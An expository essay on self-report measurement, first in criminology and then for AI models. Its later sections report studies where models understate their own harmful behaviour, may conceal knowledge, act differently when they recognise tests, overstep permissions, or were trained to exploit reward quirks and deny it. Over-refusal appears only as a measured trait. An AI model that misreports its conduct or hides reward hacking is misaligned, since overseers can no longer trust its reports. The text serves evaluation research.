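Short and Nye (1959), in *Extent of Unrecorded Juvenile Delinquency*, paid more attention to method. They gave anonymous questionnaires to students at high schools in three western cities and three midwestern communities, and also surveyed teenagers in training schools for delinquents. They found few significant differences in self-reported delinquency between social classes, and where the classes did differ, the highest was the more delinquent as often as the lowest. Official cases, however, came disproportionately from the lower classes.

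The questionnaire distinguished between groups that should differ. On a seven-item scale, 86% of the high-school boys scored below a cut-off, compared with 14% of the training-school boys. A researcher who treated the training-school boys as "delinquents" and the high-school boys as "non-delinquents" would still misclassify about one in seven of each group.

In an earlier phase of their research, Short and Nye also asked about arrests. College men reported an arrest for 0.3% of their property offences, while boys in training schools reported one for almost 14%, a rate more than 40 times as high. Selection explains part of the gap, since boys who are never caught do not end up in training schools. Even so, the gap shows how badly arrest records can misrepresent the difference in offending between two groups.

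### Biased policing or bad questionnaires?

Weis's *Issues in the Measurement of Criminal Careers* describes two ways to reconcile the conflicting findings on class and crime. One is to trust the self-reports and treat the official data as biased. If the police are quicker to arrest poor teenagers, the records will make them look more delinquent than richer teenagers who offend just as often. The other is to trust the official data and treat the questionnaires as flawed, in which case better questionnaires should show the link between class and crime.

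Weis adds that researchers had exaggerated the link in the official data. Much of the evidence came from comparing neighbourhoods, and correlations between areas are usually much stronger than correlations between individuals. Suppose half of all boys live in poor districts, where 12% have a police record, and half live in rich districts, where 8% do. Poverty and the share of boys with a record are perfectly correlated across districts, but the correlation across individual boys is only 0.07.

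Reviews of the evidence on individuals disagreed about whether class is linked to crime. In 1978, Charles Tittle, Wayne Villemez and Douglas Smith found no important relationship between class and officially recorded crime and called the link a myth. John Braithwaite reviewed the research in 1981 and found some support for a link. A study of 7,719 boys in Stockholm found no important relationship between a family's social position and whether a boy had a police record.

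The most direct test is to apply both measures to the same people. Weis discusses five major studies that did this, and in all five the two measures gave similar results on class. Only one found that lower-class teenagers offended more, and the difference was small. The measures disagreed in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, which has followed more than 400 London males since they were 8. Boys from lower-class families were more likely to have a conviction between the ages of 17 and 20, but class was unrelated to the offending they reported at 18.

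### Victims as a third source

In 1979, Michael Hindelang, Travis Hirschi and Joseph Weis added a third source, surveys of crime victims. In an early national survey in the US, victims said they had reported fewer than half of the incidents to the police.

A survey can be less complete than an official record. Weis points out that between 1850 and 1900, the US census asked households how many of their members had died in the past year. Households reported fewer than half as many deaths as were registered, and the census dropped the question. Officials could do this because they trusted the death register, but no register of crimes is as complete.

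Hindelang and his colleagues compared the characteristics of offenders in self-reports, victim surveys and the Uniform Crime Reports, which the FBI compiles from police figures. If biased policing fully explained why self-reports and police figures differed, victims' descriptions of offenders should have resembled the self-reports, because neither depends on the police. Thornberry and Krohn explain in *Comparison of Self-Report and Official Data for Measuring Crime* that the victims' descriptions were closer to the police figures. Hindelang and his colleagues concluded that the self-report questionnaires had left out the more serious crimes, which appear in both arrest data and victim surveys. Self-reports and police figures therefore gave different pictures of offenders partly because they covered different acts.

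This evidence is less informative about offenders' class than about their sex, age or race. A victim can often describe a mugger's sex and approximate age but rarely knows how much the mugger's parents earn, and most burglary victims never see the burglar. Victim surveys also cover only some crimes, and researchers cannot match the survey results to the records of individual offenders.

In England, some of the people who popularised the idea of the dark figure used it to argue against these surveys, according to *Brooding Over the Dark Figure of Crime* (de Castelbajac, 2014).

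### What the questionnaires missed

Short and Nye's work shows what Hindelang and his colleagues were criticising. Their questionnaire did ask about gang fights and large thefts, but their seven-item scale covered only:

- driving without a licence
- stealing things worth less than $2
- drinking
- skipping school
- damaging property
- having sex
- defying parents

None of these is a violent crime.

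Respondents could also exaggerate without meaning to. Thornberry and Krohn mention teenagers who reported hiding a classmate's books as theft, or play-fighting with a sibling as serious assault.

The answer options were also too coarse. Short and Nye offered "no", "once or twice", "several times" and "often", so a teenager who had stolen 5 times might give the same answer as one who had stolen 50 times. In 1980, Delbert Elliott and Suzanne Ageton pointed out that a small number of young people commit a large share of serious offences. A scale that stops at "often" or "10 or more" hides how much these offenders differ from everyone else.

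This could conceal a difference between classes. Suppose, as an invented example, that we compare 100 poorer teenagers with 100 richer ones, and that 60 in each group have never stolen anything. In the poorer group, 30 have stolen twice and 10 have stolen 50 times. In the richer group, 38 have stolen twice and 2 have stolen 50 times.

| Way of scoring | Poorer teenagers | Richer teenagers | Ratio |
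|---|---|---|---|
| Number who have ever stolen | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Thefts, counting at most 10 per person | 160 | 96 | 1.7 |
| All thefts | 560 | 176 | 3.2 |

If the police make an arrest for one theft in 50, regardless of who commits it, they will make about 11 arrests in the poorer group and 3 or 4 in the richer one. A survey that asks only whether people have ever stolen will then appear to contradict the arrest data, even though everyone answers honestly and the police are fair.

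Elliott and Ageton used the National Youth Survey, which began with a representative sample of 1,725 Americans aged 11 to 17. Respondents reported how many times they had committed each act, with no upper limit. Lower-class teenagers reported a moderately higher number of serious crimes against people and property. Later analyses of the same survey found small to moderate class differences, which were larger for the number of offences than for the share of teenagers who had offended. One would expect this pattern if frequent offenders account for much of the difference.

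The result strengthens the case against the early questionnaires but doesn't settle the dispute over class. Weis calls the survey a major exception because most other self-report studies had found no significant relationship with class. He also notes that the researchers had not yet published a direct comparison with the respondents' police records.

Questionnaires have since become much longer. Thornberry and Krohn describe one with 32 questions about delinquency and 12 about drugs. For the most serious recent act of each type, the interviewer asks "Could you tell me what you did?" and follows up with 2 to 14 more questions if the answer is unclear. Researchers can then remove the hidden books and the play-fighting from the data.

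### Would people give the same answers twice?

To test whether people give consistent answers about their own crimes, David Huizinga and Elliott re-interviewed 177 randomly chosen members of the National Youth Survey about four weeks after their first interview. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.75 for the total number of acts (frequency) and 0.84 for the number of different kinds of act (variety). Frequency is probably less reliable because it depends heavily on how well a few frequent offenders remember large numbers of acts.

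Reliability varied by type of offence, from 0.52 for the frequency of felony theft to 0.93 for the frequency of illegal services, with an average of 0.74 across 22 estimates. Yet in another analysis of the same interviews, people answered most consistently about serious offences, including felony theft, with 96% to 100% changing their count by no more than two acts. These results are compatible because, if almost everyone answers zero both times, agreement is high, but the correlation depends on a handful of people and can drop sharply if a few of them change their answers.

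Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis found even higher reliability among Seattle teenagers, with most correlations above 0.9. But they repeated the questions after only 45 minutes, so memory may have inflated the figures. They concluded that any serious flaw in self-reports was more likely to be in their validity.

### Checking self-reports against records

Criminologists have no trusted standard for checking self-reports, except those about drug use, so Thornberry and Krohn treat agreement between flawed measures as the best available evidence that self-reports are valid.

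People are fairly accurate about their contacts with the police. In Seattle, the correlations between self-reported contacts and official records ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. Michael Maxfield, Barbara Weiler and Cathy Widom studied adults with an average age of 28, some of whom had suffered abuse or neglect as children. Of those with an arrest on record, 73% reported having been arrested, as did 21% of those without one. Some of the latter group may have been wrong, but records can also be missing because a court sealed them or the suspect gave a false name.

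If the records were correct, a survey with these error rates would give roughly the right arrest rate for a group in which 44% had been arrested, because the errors would cancel out. For a group in which 10% had been arrested, it would give 26%. *Explaining Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Measures* (Krohn, Lizotte and colleagues, 2013) found that under-reporting and over-reporting of arrests were almost equally common among young people at high risk of serious delinquency. But the bias depended largely, and nonlinearly, on how many arrests a person had on record, so multiplying everyone's answers by the same factor would not remove it.

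Admitting a recorded arrest is different from admitting a crime that nobody detected. In Seattle, the correlation between self-reported delinquency and official records was about 0.60. Even perfectly honest answers would not match the records closely, because being caught is partly luck. If boys committed an average of 20 offences each, with a standard deviation of 20, and each offence had a 2% chance of leading to an arrest, the correlation between offences and arrests would be only about 0.53. The Seattle researchers deliberately included many teenagers with police or court records, which tends to raise the correlation.

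Huizinga and Elliott made the comparison more directly, by taking offences from the arrest records of people in the National Youth Survey and looking for matching self-reports. Matching is difficult because the police may, for example, record a gang fight as disturbing the peace, so they used both a strict and a loose definition of a match. Under the strict definition, 32% of the offences were missing from the self-reports, and 48% of the people had left out at least one. Under the loose definition, these figures fell to 22% and 36%. People therefore reported most of the offences that the police knew about, but concealed or forgot a substantial share.

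### Do some groups under-report more than others?

In Seattle, the correlation between self-reported delinquency and official records was only 0.35 for African American males, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for white males, white females and African American females. Huizinga and Elliott also found that African American males left out substantially more of their recorded offences than other groups did.

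A low correlation is not enough to tell which measure is at fault. In the example with a 2% chance of arrest, suppose the police double the number of arrests in one group, making the extra arrests without regard to what the boys have done. The correlation in that group will fall from 0.53 to 0.41, even if every boy answers honestly. Unjustified arrests could also explain some of the missing matches in the National Youth Survey, because a boy who did not commit an offence has nothing to report.

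Weis gives some evidence that inaccurate self-reports were part of the cause. Among African American males with official records of delinquency, self-reported school grades were also less closely related to delinquency than expected. Since reported grades do not depend on the police, he suspects that these respondents' answers were less accurate in general.

Later research did not confirm a general difference in accuracy between black and white respondents. David Farrington and colleagues compared self-reports from boys in Pittsburgh with court petitions, the documents that begin a juvenile case. African American boys were no more or less likely than white boys to report delinquency. White boys' self-reports agreed better with the petitions, but among boys with petitions, African American boys were more likely to admit that the police had caught them. Neither group's answers were consistently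 better at predicting later petitions. Maxfield, Weiler and Widom did find that among adults with arrest records, black adults were less likely than white adults to report an arrest, but the difference was much smaller among people with many arrests.

Thornberry and Krohn call the racial differences disturbing and say it is hard to tell whether the self-reports, the official records or both are at fault. Researchers who compare racial groups should therefore check whether their conclusions hold with both measures.

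### How crimes drop out of police records

Official figures depend on whether the police record a crime and how they classify it. *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a study of political pressure and crime reporting in the US, describes how local police departments compiled their own statistics and sent them to the FBI. Public attention focused on seven "index" crimes, one of which was theft of property worth $50 or more. If an officer valued a stolen bicycle at $45 instead of $55, the theft dropped out of the index. A police chief under pressure to reduce crime could therefore improve the figures without preventing any thefts.

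Police figures can miss crimes that appear in a victim survey because victims didn't report them or because police didn't record the reports. Suppose victims report 60% of crimes and police record 80% of those reports, so that official figures cover 48% of all crimes. If police then start recording every report, recorded crime will rise by 25% even though the number of crimes hasn't changed. Researchers can separate a change in victims' reporting from a change in police recording if they also ask victims whether they told the police.

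Even complete police records miss crimes that nobody reports. In 1946, Fred Murphy, Mary Shirley and Helen Witmer studied social workers' notes on boys who had been through juvenile court. Fewer than 1.5% of the offences in the notes had led to an official complaint.

The ratio of self-reported to official offences varies with the type of offence, so multiplying official figures by a single overall ratio can be misleading. Suppose a group of men commits 10,000 shop thefts and 500 burglaries, and each type of offence leads to 100 convictions. Overall, there are 52.5 offences for every conviction, but there are only five burglaries for every burglary conviction. For a man with two burglary convictions, the overall ratio gives an estimate of 105 burglaries, while the burglary ratio gives 10. Researchers on the Cambridge study have therefore calculated the ratio separately for each type of offence.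 The ratio can also differ greatly between people, as Short and Nye's arrest figures show.

### Asking sensitive questions

The simplest way to encourage honest answers is to make a survey anonymous, as Porterfield did and as Short and Nye did. But researchers then cannot check a person's answers against police records or interview the same person again.

In Seattle, Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis interviewed some teenagers and gave others a questionnaire, and they asked some for their names and let others stay anonymous. Across these conditions, self-reported delinquency was related to other characteristics much as theory predicted, with a few exceptions that formed no pattern. This suggests that the conclusions did not depend heavily on anonymity. The answers could still have been incomplete, because the correlations would look the same if everyone left out half of their offences.

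Randomized response protects people even when the interviewer knows who they are. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin that only they can see. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 560 people say "yes", about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The other 60 come from the roughly 500 people who answered honestly, so the estimate is that 12% have committed the offence. In general:

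estimated rate = 2 × share who say "yes" − 1

The coin adds a lot of random error. The 95% confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 2 points if all 1,000 people had answered a direct question honestly. Matching that precision would take about nine times as many respondents, or about 100 times as many if only 1% of people had committed the offence.

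Whether randomized response is worthwhile depends on how many people would otherwise lie and on the sample size. If 12% of people have committed the offence and a quarter of them deny it when asked directly, the direct estimate will be 9%. With 1,000 respondents, that 3-point error is about as large as the typical random error from the coin, so neither method is clearly better. With 10,000 respondents, the typical random error falls to about 1 point, and randomized response is more accurate.

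The method also relies on people who get heads saying "yes" as instructed, but some may refuse because they don't want to appear guilty. If 5% of the people who get heads say "no", the estimate falls from 12% to 7%, which is worse than the estimate from the direct question.

A list experiment hides individual answers without using a coin. Researchers give a random half of the sample four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have stolen from a shop". People say only how many statements apply to them. If the averages are 1.80 and 1.92, the difference of 0.12 suggests that 12% have stolen from a shop. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 24%. The protection also fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because the answer "five" reveals the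 theft.

Both methods estimate a rate for a group without showing which individuals offended, so researchers can't use them to follow a person's criminal career. In their basic form, they also don't measure how often people offend, which is what Elliott and Ageton found missing from the early surveys. Thornberry and Krohn cautiously suggest that randomized response could make answers more accurate, as could computer interviews in which people listen to recorded questions.

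### What the debate settled

Self-report surveys are now a standard tool of criminology, although the criminologist Don Gibbons dismissed them in 1979 as a fad that had already faded. Thornberry and Krohn judge them acceptably reliable and valid for most research.

For most questions about who offends, the choice between self-reports and official records matters less than critics of either expected. Weis finds that the two largely agree on how crime relates to sex, age, school performance, delinquent friends and poor parental supervision. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods are prone to different errors, such as teenagers lying on questionnaires and police prejudice affecting arrest records.

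Official records include dates, which makes them better than self-reports for studying the order of a person's offences and the length of their criminal career. Self-reports are better for estimating how many people offend and how often. They also let researchers ask about family, school and friends in the same interview.

The dispute over class narrowed but did not end. In 1982, Terence Thornberry and Margaret Farnworth re-examined data on a group of males from Philadelphia, measuring social status mainly by education. When the males were juveniles, neither self-reports nor arrest records showed an important link between status and crime. When they were adults, both measures showed more crime among those of lower status. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from generalising about "crime" from studies of teenagers.

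Criminologists still know least about the most serious offenders. Weis cites evidence from Seattle that people with official records who had committed the most serious crimes were the most likely to under-report. Young people with convictions for violence tend to have a low pulse, but a low pulse does not predict self-reported violence. Weis suggests that under-reporting could explain this mismatch. If the most serious offenders conceal more, self-reports would hide a real relationship between pulse and violence. Alternatively, a low pulse may be linked to being convicted rather than to violence itself.

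Gomes, Maia and Farrington still treat it as an open question how far criminological conclusions depend on the choice of measure. They propose using systematic observation more, in which researchers watch for offences themselves. This method doesn't rely on offenders' memories or police discretion, but most offenders try not to be seen, and early researchers who observed gangs saw only a small part of the crime.

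## Can an AI system's own reports stand in for its behaviour?

Asking a model about its behaviour costs almost nothing, and a question can cover situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage as a test. Criminologists found people's reports of their own crimes useful despite their flaws, so AI developers might hope for the same from models. The company with the invented coding agent could ask it three kinds of question:

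- A questionnaire asks the agent to describe itself, for example by rating how far it agrees with "I stay within my permissions".
- A request for a prediction asks what the agent would do, such as how often it would change an unauthorised file in a given kind of project.
- A request for an admission comes after a task and asks whether the agent overstepped.

Surveys of offenders mostly ask them to admit what they have done, whereas much of the research on AI systems has used questionnaires and predictions, for which the model has no past act to report.

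### What a questionnaire assumes

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a scenario in a few lines and ask a language model what it would do or what would be right. In one such test, the model plays a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Picking the safe option shows that the model can tell which option is safe.

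They argue that a developer who infers safe behaviour from such answers makes two assumptions. One is that a bare model's answers carry over to an agent, which is the same model inside a scaffold that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The other is that its behaviour carries over to every relevant situation in real use.

They give four reasons to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers show how an agent would behave. First, the two receive different inputs. In their invented example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in that position would instead receive a stream of office material, including chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a list of files, none of which mentions copying. Second, the agent acts through many small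 steps, each of which may look harmless, while the model answering the questionnaire chooses yes or no. Third, the agent gets feedback and adapts over a long task. Fourth, the agent's scaffold prompts it to plan and remember, which changes how the model processes the same facts.

Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite bears directly on harmful behaviour. In one study, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even without any trick to get round their training. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence is less relevant. One scaffold raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but this is a change in what the model could do and is weak evidence about what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence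 is preliminary and the question open.

A questionnaire could still rank models correctly if turning them into agents made them all worse by the same amount, but the scaffold that Gringras tested lowered one model's sycophancy score and raised another's. That scaffold only split questions into parts, so a full agent might differ even more from the bare model.

Some behaviour varies too much between situations for a single self-report to describe it. Claude Code sometimes went beyond its scope in test scenarios without a consent declaration but never in matched scenarios with one, so no single answer to "do you exceed your permissions?" could be right for both. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. These problems affect most benchmarks, but self-reports also require the model to be able to describe its own conduct and to do so honestly.

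### Comparing questionnaire answers with behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models two questionnaires designed for people, one measuring the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the other measuring self-regulation. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer.

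About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Chance alone should produce about 5% at the usual threshold, so some answers probably were related to behaviour. But 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, and chance would give 50%. A developer who relied on human psychology to interpret the answers would therefore have been wrong about half the time. Only one model, Qwen3-235B, matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

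Han and colleagues also told models to adopt a personality. Telling them to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

The Big Five may be too broad to predict behaviour in a card game. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions more closely to the behaviour. They took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as statements about the advice a model gives. They then used each statement to generate realistic requests for advice with two possible courses of action, one that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. After human checks, 2,262 scenarios remained. They sampled 20 free-form answers per scenario from each of 25 models, and another model sorted the answers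 by the action they recommended.

The study compared self-reports with advice using only scenarios on which people were divided, because a model may recommend an action that nearly everyone considers sensible whatever its general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is hard to interpret on its own, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to 50% of scenarios. More seriously, the models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked against each other on the same trait in their advice. The study measures advice to users, and an agent's actions may differ from its advice.

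Questionnaires designed for humans may also lack the right vocabulary for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about behaviour that varies between models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave every item to 25 models 30 times. The answers to the direct statements fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The questionnaire had excellent internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait.

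He then collected behaviour to compare with the self-reports. Each model answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, giving 2,500 samples. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the samples on the five traits, and three AI graders rated all of them. Across the 25 models, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Random error in the human ratings does not explain this result, because even with that error a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait.

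| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI graders | Human ratings and AI graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Guardedness, or caution, is the trait closest to safety, and human ratings were most reliable on it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below the average model on guardedness in its self-reports, but slightly above average in human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below average in its self-reports, but almost two standard deviations above average in human ratings. Verbosity was the partial exception to this mismatch, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and models with higher self-reported verbosity did not write noticeably more words.

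With only 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is rough. The low average is much better established, and so is the finding that a questionnaire can be highly reliable without predicting behaviour. Contreras also found almost no correlation (−0.07 on average) between the models' rankings on direct statements and their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies. Answers that depend this much on the question format are unlikely to predict behaviour in real situations.

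Checking self-reports only against AI graders can make them look more valid than they are. For responsiveness, the self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the graders' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so a developer who used only the graders would have concluded that the self-reports worked. Contreras suggests that models and graders may share an idea of what a good assistant is like. The difference between the two correlations is significant at p = 0.04, but this is one uncorrected test.

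### Can a model predict its own conduct?

A model might do better if asked for a specific prediction and given the information to make one. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on nine evaluations. These covered knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy, gaming a scoring system, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's policy, handing customers over to a human, and scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones, and counted the leading models with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate entries, making twelve in total.

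Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A high correlation would mean the model can predict where it behaves worst, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where the measured rates were too noisy or too uniform to predict. They used one set of conditions to choose prompts and settle their main claims, then scored the predictions once on another set.

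The correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour was 0.04 when the model had only a description of the situation, 0.19 when it had its own measured rates on other conditions, and 0.24 when it had the exact test items. The highest of these correlations accounts for about 6% of the variation in behaviour.

#### The generic-agent control

Even this modest success might not involve any self-knowledge, since anyone who reads a difficult question can guess that AI systems will often get it wrong. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and also used what other models had predicted about themselves.

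| Information given | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Questions about the model itself produced the worst predictions, when they should have produced the best if models had useful knowledge of themselves. With the exact items, the difference between asking about the model and asking about agents in general could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). The 0.35 in the last column somewhat favours the other models, because it is based on an average of their answers, which removes some random error. A fairer comparison uses a single model's answers, which correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

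Given records of their past behaviour, the models predicted their own behaviour no better than an outside model did. They scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the twelve entries, scored 0.28 using the same records.

On some evaluations, models behave so similarly that each has little to know about itself in particular. Models find the same exam subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in knowledge scores is specific to the model. For the airline tasks the share is much higher, up to about 97%. The strongest hint of self-knowledge in the data also comes from these tasks. When models could see the items, their answers about themselves predicted their behaviour better than their answers about agents in general, with correlations 0.20 higher on both airline evaluations. However, other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour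 about as well as its own did (0.24 and 0.21, compared with 0.11 and 0.22), and each model's correlation rests on only seven conditions. The models also saw only the start of each airline conversation, so their predictions may have been poor because a long exchange is hard to foresee.

A model's behaviour correlated at 0.53 with the average behaviour of the other models, more than twice its correlation with the model's best self-predictions. If the coding company cannot test its agent in some setting, it may learn more from testing similar agents than from asking its own agent how it would behave.

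#### A flattering bias

Models did answer differently when asked about "you" rather than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models saw the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had correctly predicted in advance that models would understate harmful behaviour.

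Suppose the company's agent would overstep in 20% of tasks in some risky setting, and that it predicts the same rate for agents in general. With a bias of 15 points, it would predict a rate of 5% for itself. Asking about agents in general removes much of this bias without making the predictions less accurate. Even when shown the whole scenario, models predicted rates of almost exactly 0% for themselves in the scenarios about blackmail, leaks and deaths.

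#### Do models know more than they admit?

These denials could mean that models can predict their behaviour but avoid incriminating answers. Blandfort and Pawar therefore tried the list experiment, which survey researchers use for sensitive questions. Respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them. They ran it on the six smaller models and four evaluations, with 100 runs for each unit. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.10), although the experiment used roughly half of all the calls they made to collect predictions.

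The models may have had nothing to reveal, but the list experiment could also have missed something they were concealing. A list experiment protects people because the estimate describes a group and hides each member's answer. When all 100 answers come from the same model, the estimate describes that model. A model that was concealing something and could work this out would have no more reason to reveal it through the list than in answer to a direct question.

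Some results suggest that models conceal what they know. In the tool misuse evaluation, models always denied misuse when asked about themselves or any other named model, but gave graded, more informative answers when asked about agents in general. The knowledge they withheld seems to be general knowledge about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

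#### Larger models and extra training

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear advantage for the leading models over the smaller ones on the four evaluations where they could compare them. The leading models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest advantage is still possible. Reasoning improved two of the three leading models' predictions from the test items, but it improved their predictions about agents in general just as much.

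Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but the improvement did not extend to other kinds of behaviour or question. The training also changed the behaviour, so the model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. A second round of training could change the behaviour again.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that earlier studies had used the wrong questions. Even in people, correlations between the Big Five personality traits and specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. The theory of planned behaviour, a framework from social psychology, focuses instead on what someone intends to do in a particular situation, and in people such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. For the card game, this means asking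 the model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in that game, rather than whether it is generally cautious.

The study tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Each model did every task about 54 times, with different random seeds, temperatures, system prompts and policies to evaluate, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between stated intentions or attitudes and behaviour was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The average across these three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five traits had correlations with behaviour of only 0.06 to 0.07.

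For implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so the more firmly a model stated that it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. But it also means that the answer a company finds most reassuring may come with the worst behaviour. Results differed widely between models, with an average of 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

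A model's self-reports are more likely to match its behaviour when both are collected in the same conversation, because the model can see its earlier answers when it acts. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, which shifts what they say, what they do, or both. When they moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour largely disappeared for sycophancy but survived for honesty and implicit bias. The stability of the behaviour followed a similar pattern. Implicit bias barely changed between conversations, honesty was partly stable, and sycophancy was not stable at all. No self-report could predict a tendency that depends entirely on the conversation. Giving the models a fixed persona made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match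 those reports.

These results conflict with the negative ones less than they appear to, because the studies calculated different correlations. Contreras compared models with each other, which is what a customer choosing between agents needs. Blandfort and Pawar compared situations for one model, which would tell the company where to watch its agent most closely. Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of one model under different prompts and settings. Their result means that when a prompt shifts a model's stated intentions, its behaviour often shifts too. A model's reports could track its behaviour in this way and still be wrong about how it compares with other models.

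The company could use this by asking its agent before every task which permissions it intends to respect. If the question makes the agent more careful, it is a useful safeguard. But the company would then have to ask it in real use as well as in tests, because the test results would apply only to an agent that had been asked.

### Admissions after the act

A model can admit what it has done more easily than it can predict what it will do, since the evidence of a past act is usually still in its context. The difficulty for researchers is establishing what the model did. They can't calculate how many acts it fails to admit unless they have another way of finding those acts.

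*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts to train models to admit misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers trained models to write a confession after the main answer, and rewarded honesty in the confession separately from success at the task so that models would not be penalised for admitting misbehaviour. Dietz and colleagues report that this produced low miss rates. In self-report fine-tuning, another group trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions with known answers. This carried over to a harder case, in which the models admitted hidden objectives under adversarial questioning.

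A low miss rate covers only misbehaviour that the researchers could identify. If the coding company trains its agent on 500 known oversteps and the agent reports 95% of a similar set, it may still fail to report kinds of overstep that nobody knew to include. Both methods also change the weights the model uses for its tasks, so honesty training could in theory affect how well it does them.

Dietz and colleagues avoid this problem by training a small add-on that stays switched off while the model answers. Afterwards, they switch it on and ask the model to review its answer. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention a country's population for no reason. Because the researchers planted these quirks, they knew which answers contained them.

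| Reviewer | Planted cases flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the add-on | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the best add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama had never learned the quirks, so it could flag only text that looked odd. The add-on scored much higher and its explanations named the invented quirks, which suggests that it drew on what the model had learned. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four ways of asking, so the exact scores may be too high. The add-on also alters the model that answers, so it is debatable whether the answers still count as self-reports.

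Half of the answers in this test contained a planted quirk, but real misbehaviour is much rarer. Suppose the coding agent had an add-on with the same error rates. In a month with 1,000 oversteps in 1,000,000 tasks, the add-on would confess to 966 of them and to about 47,000 that never happened. Only 2% of its confessions would be true. The company could use the confessions to decide which tasks to read first, but counting them would overstate the rate of overstepping by a factor of 48.

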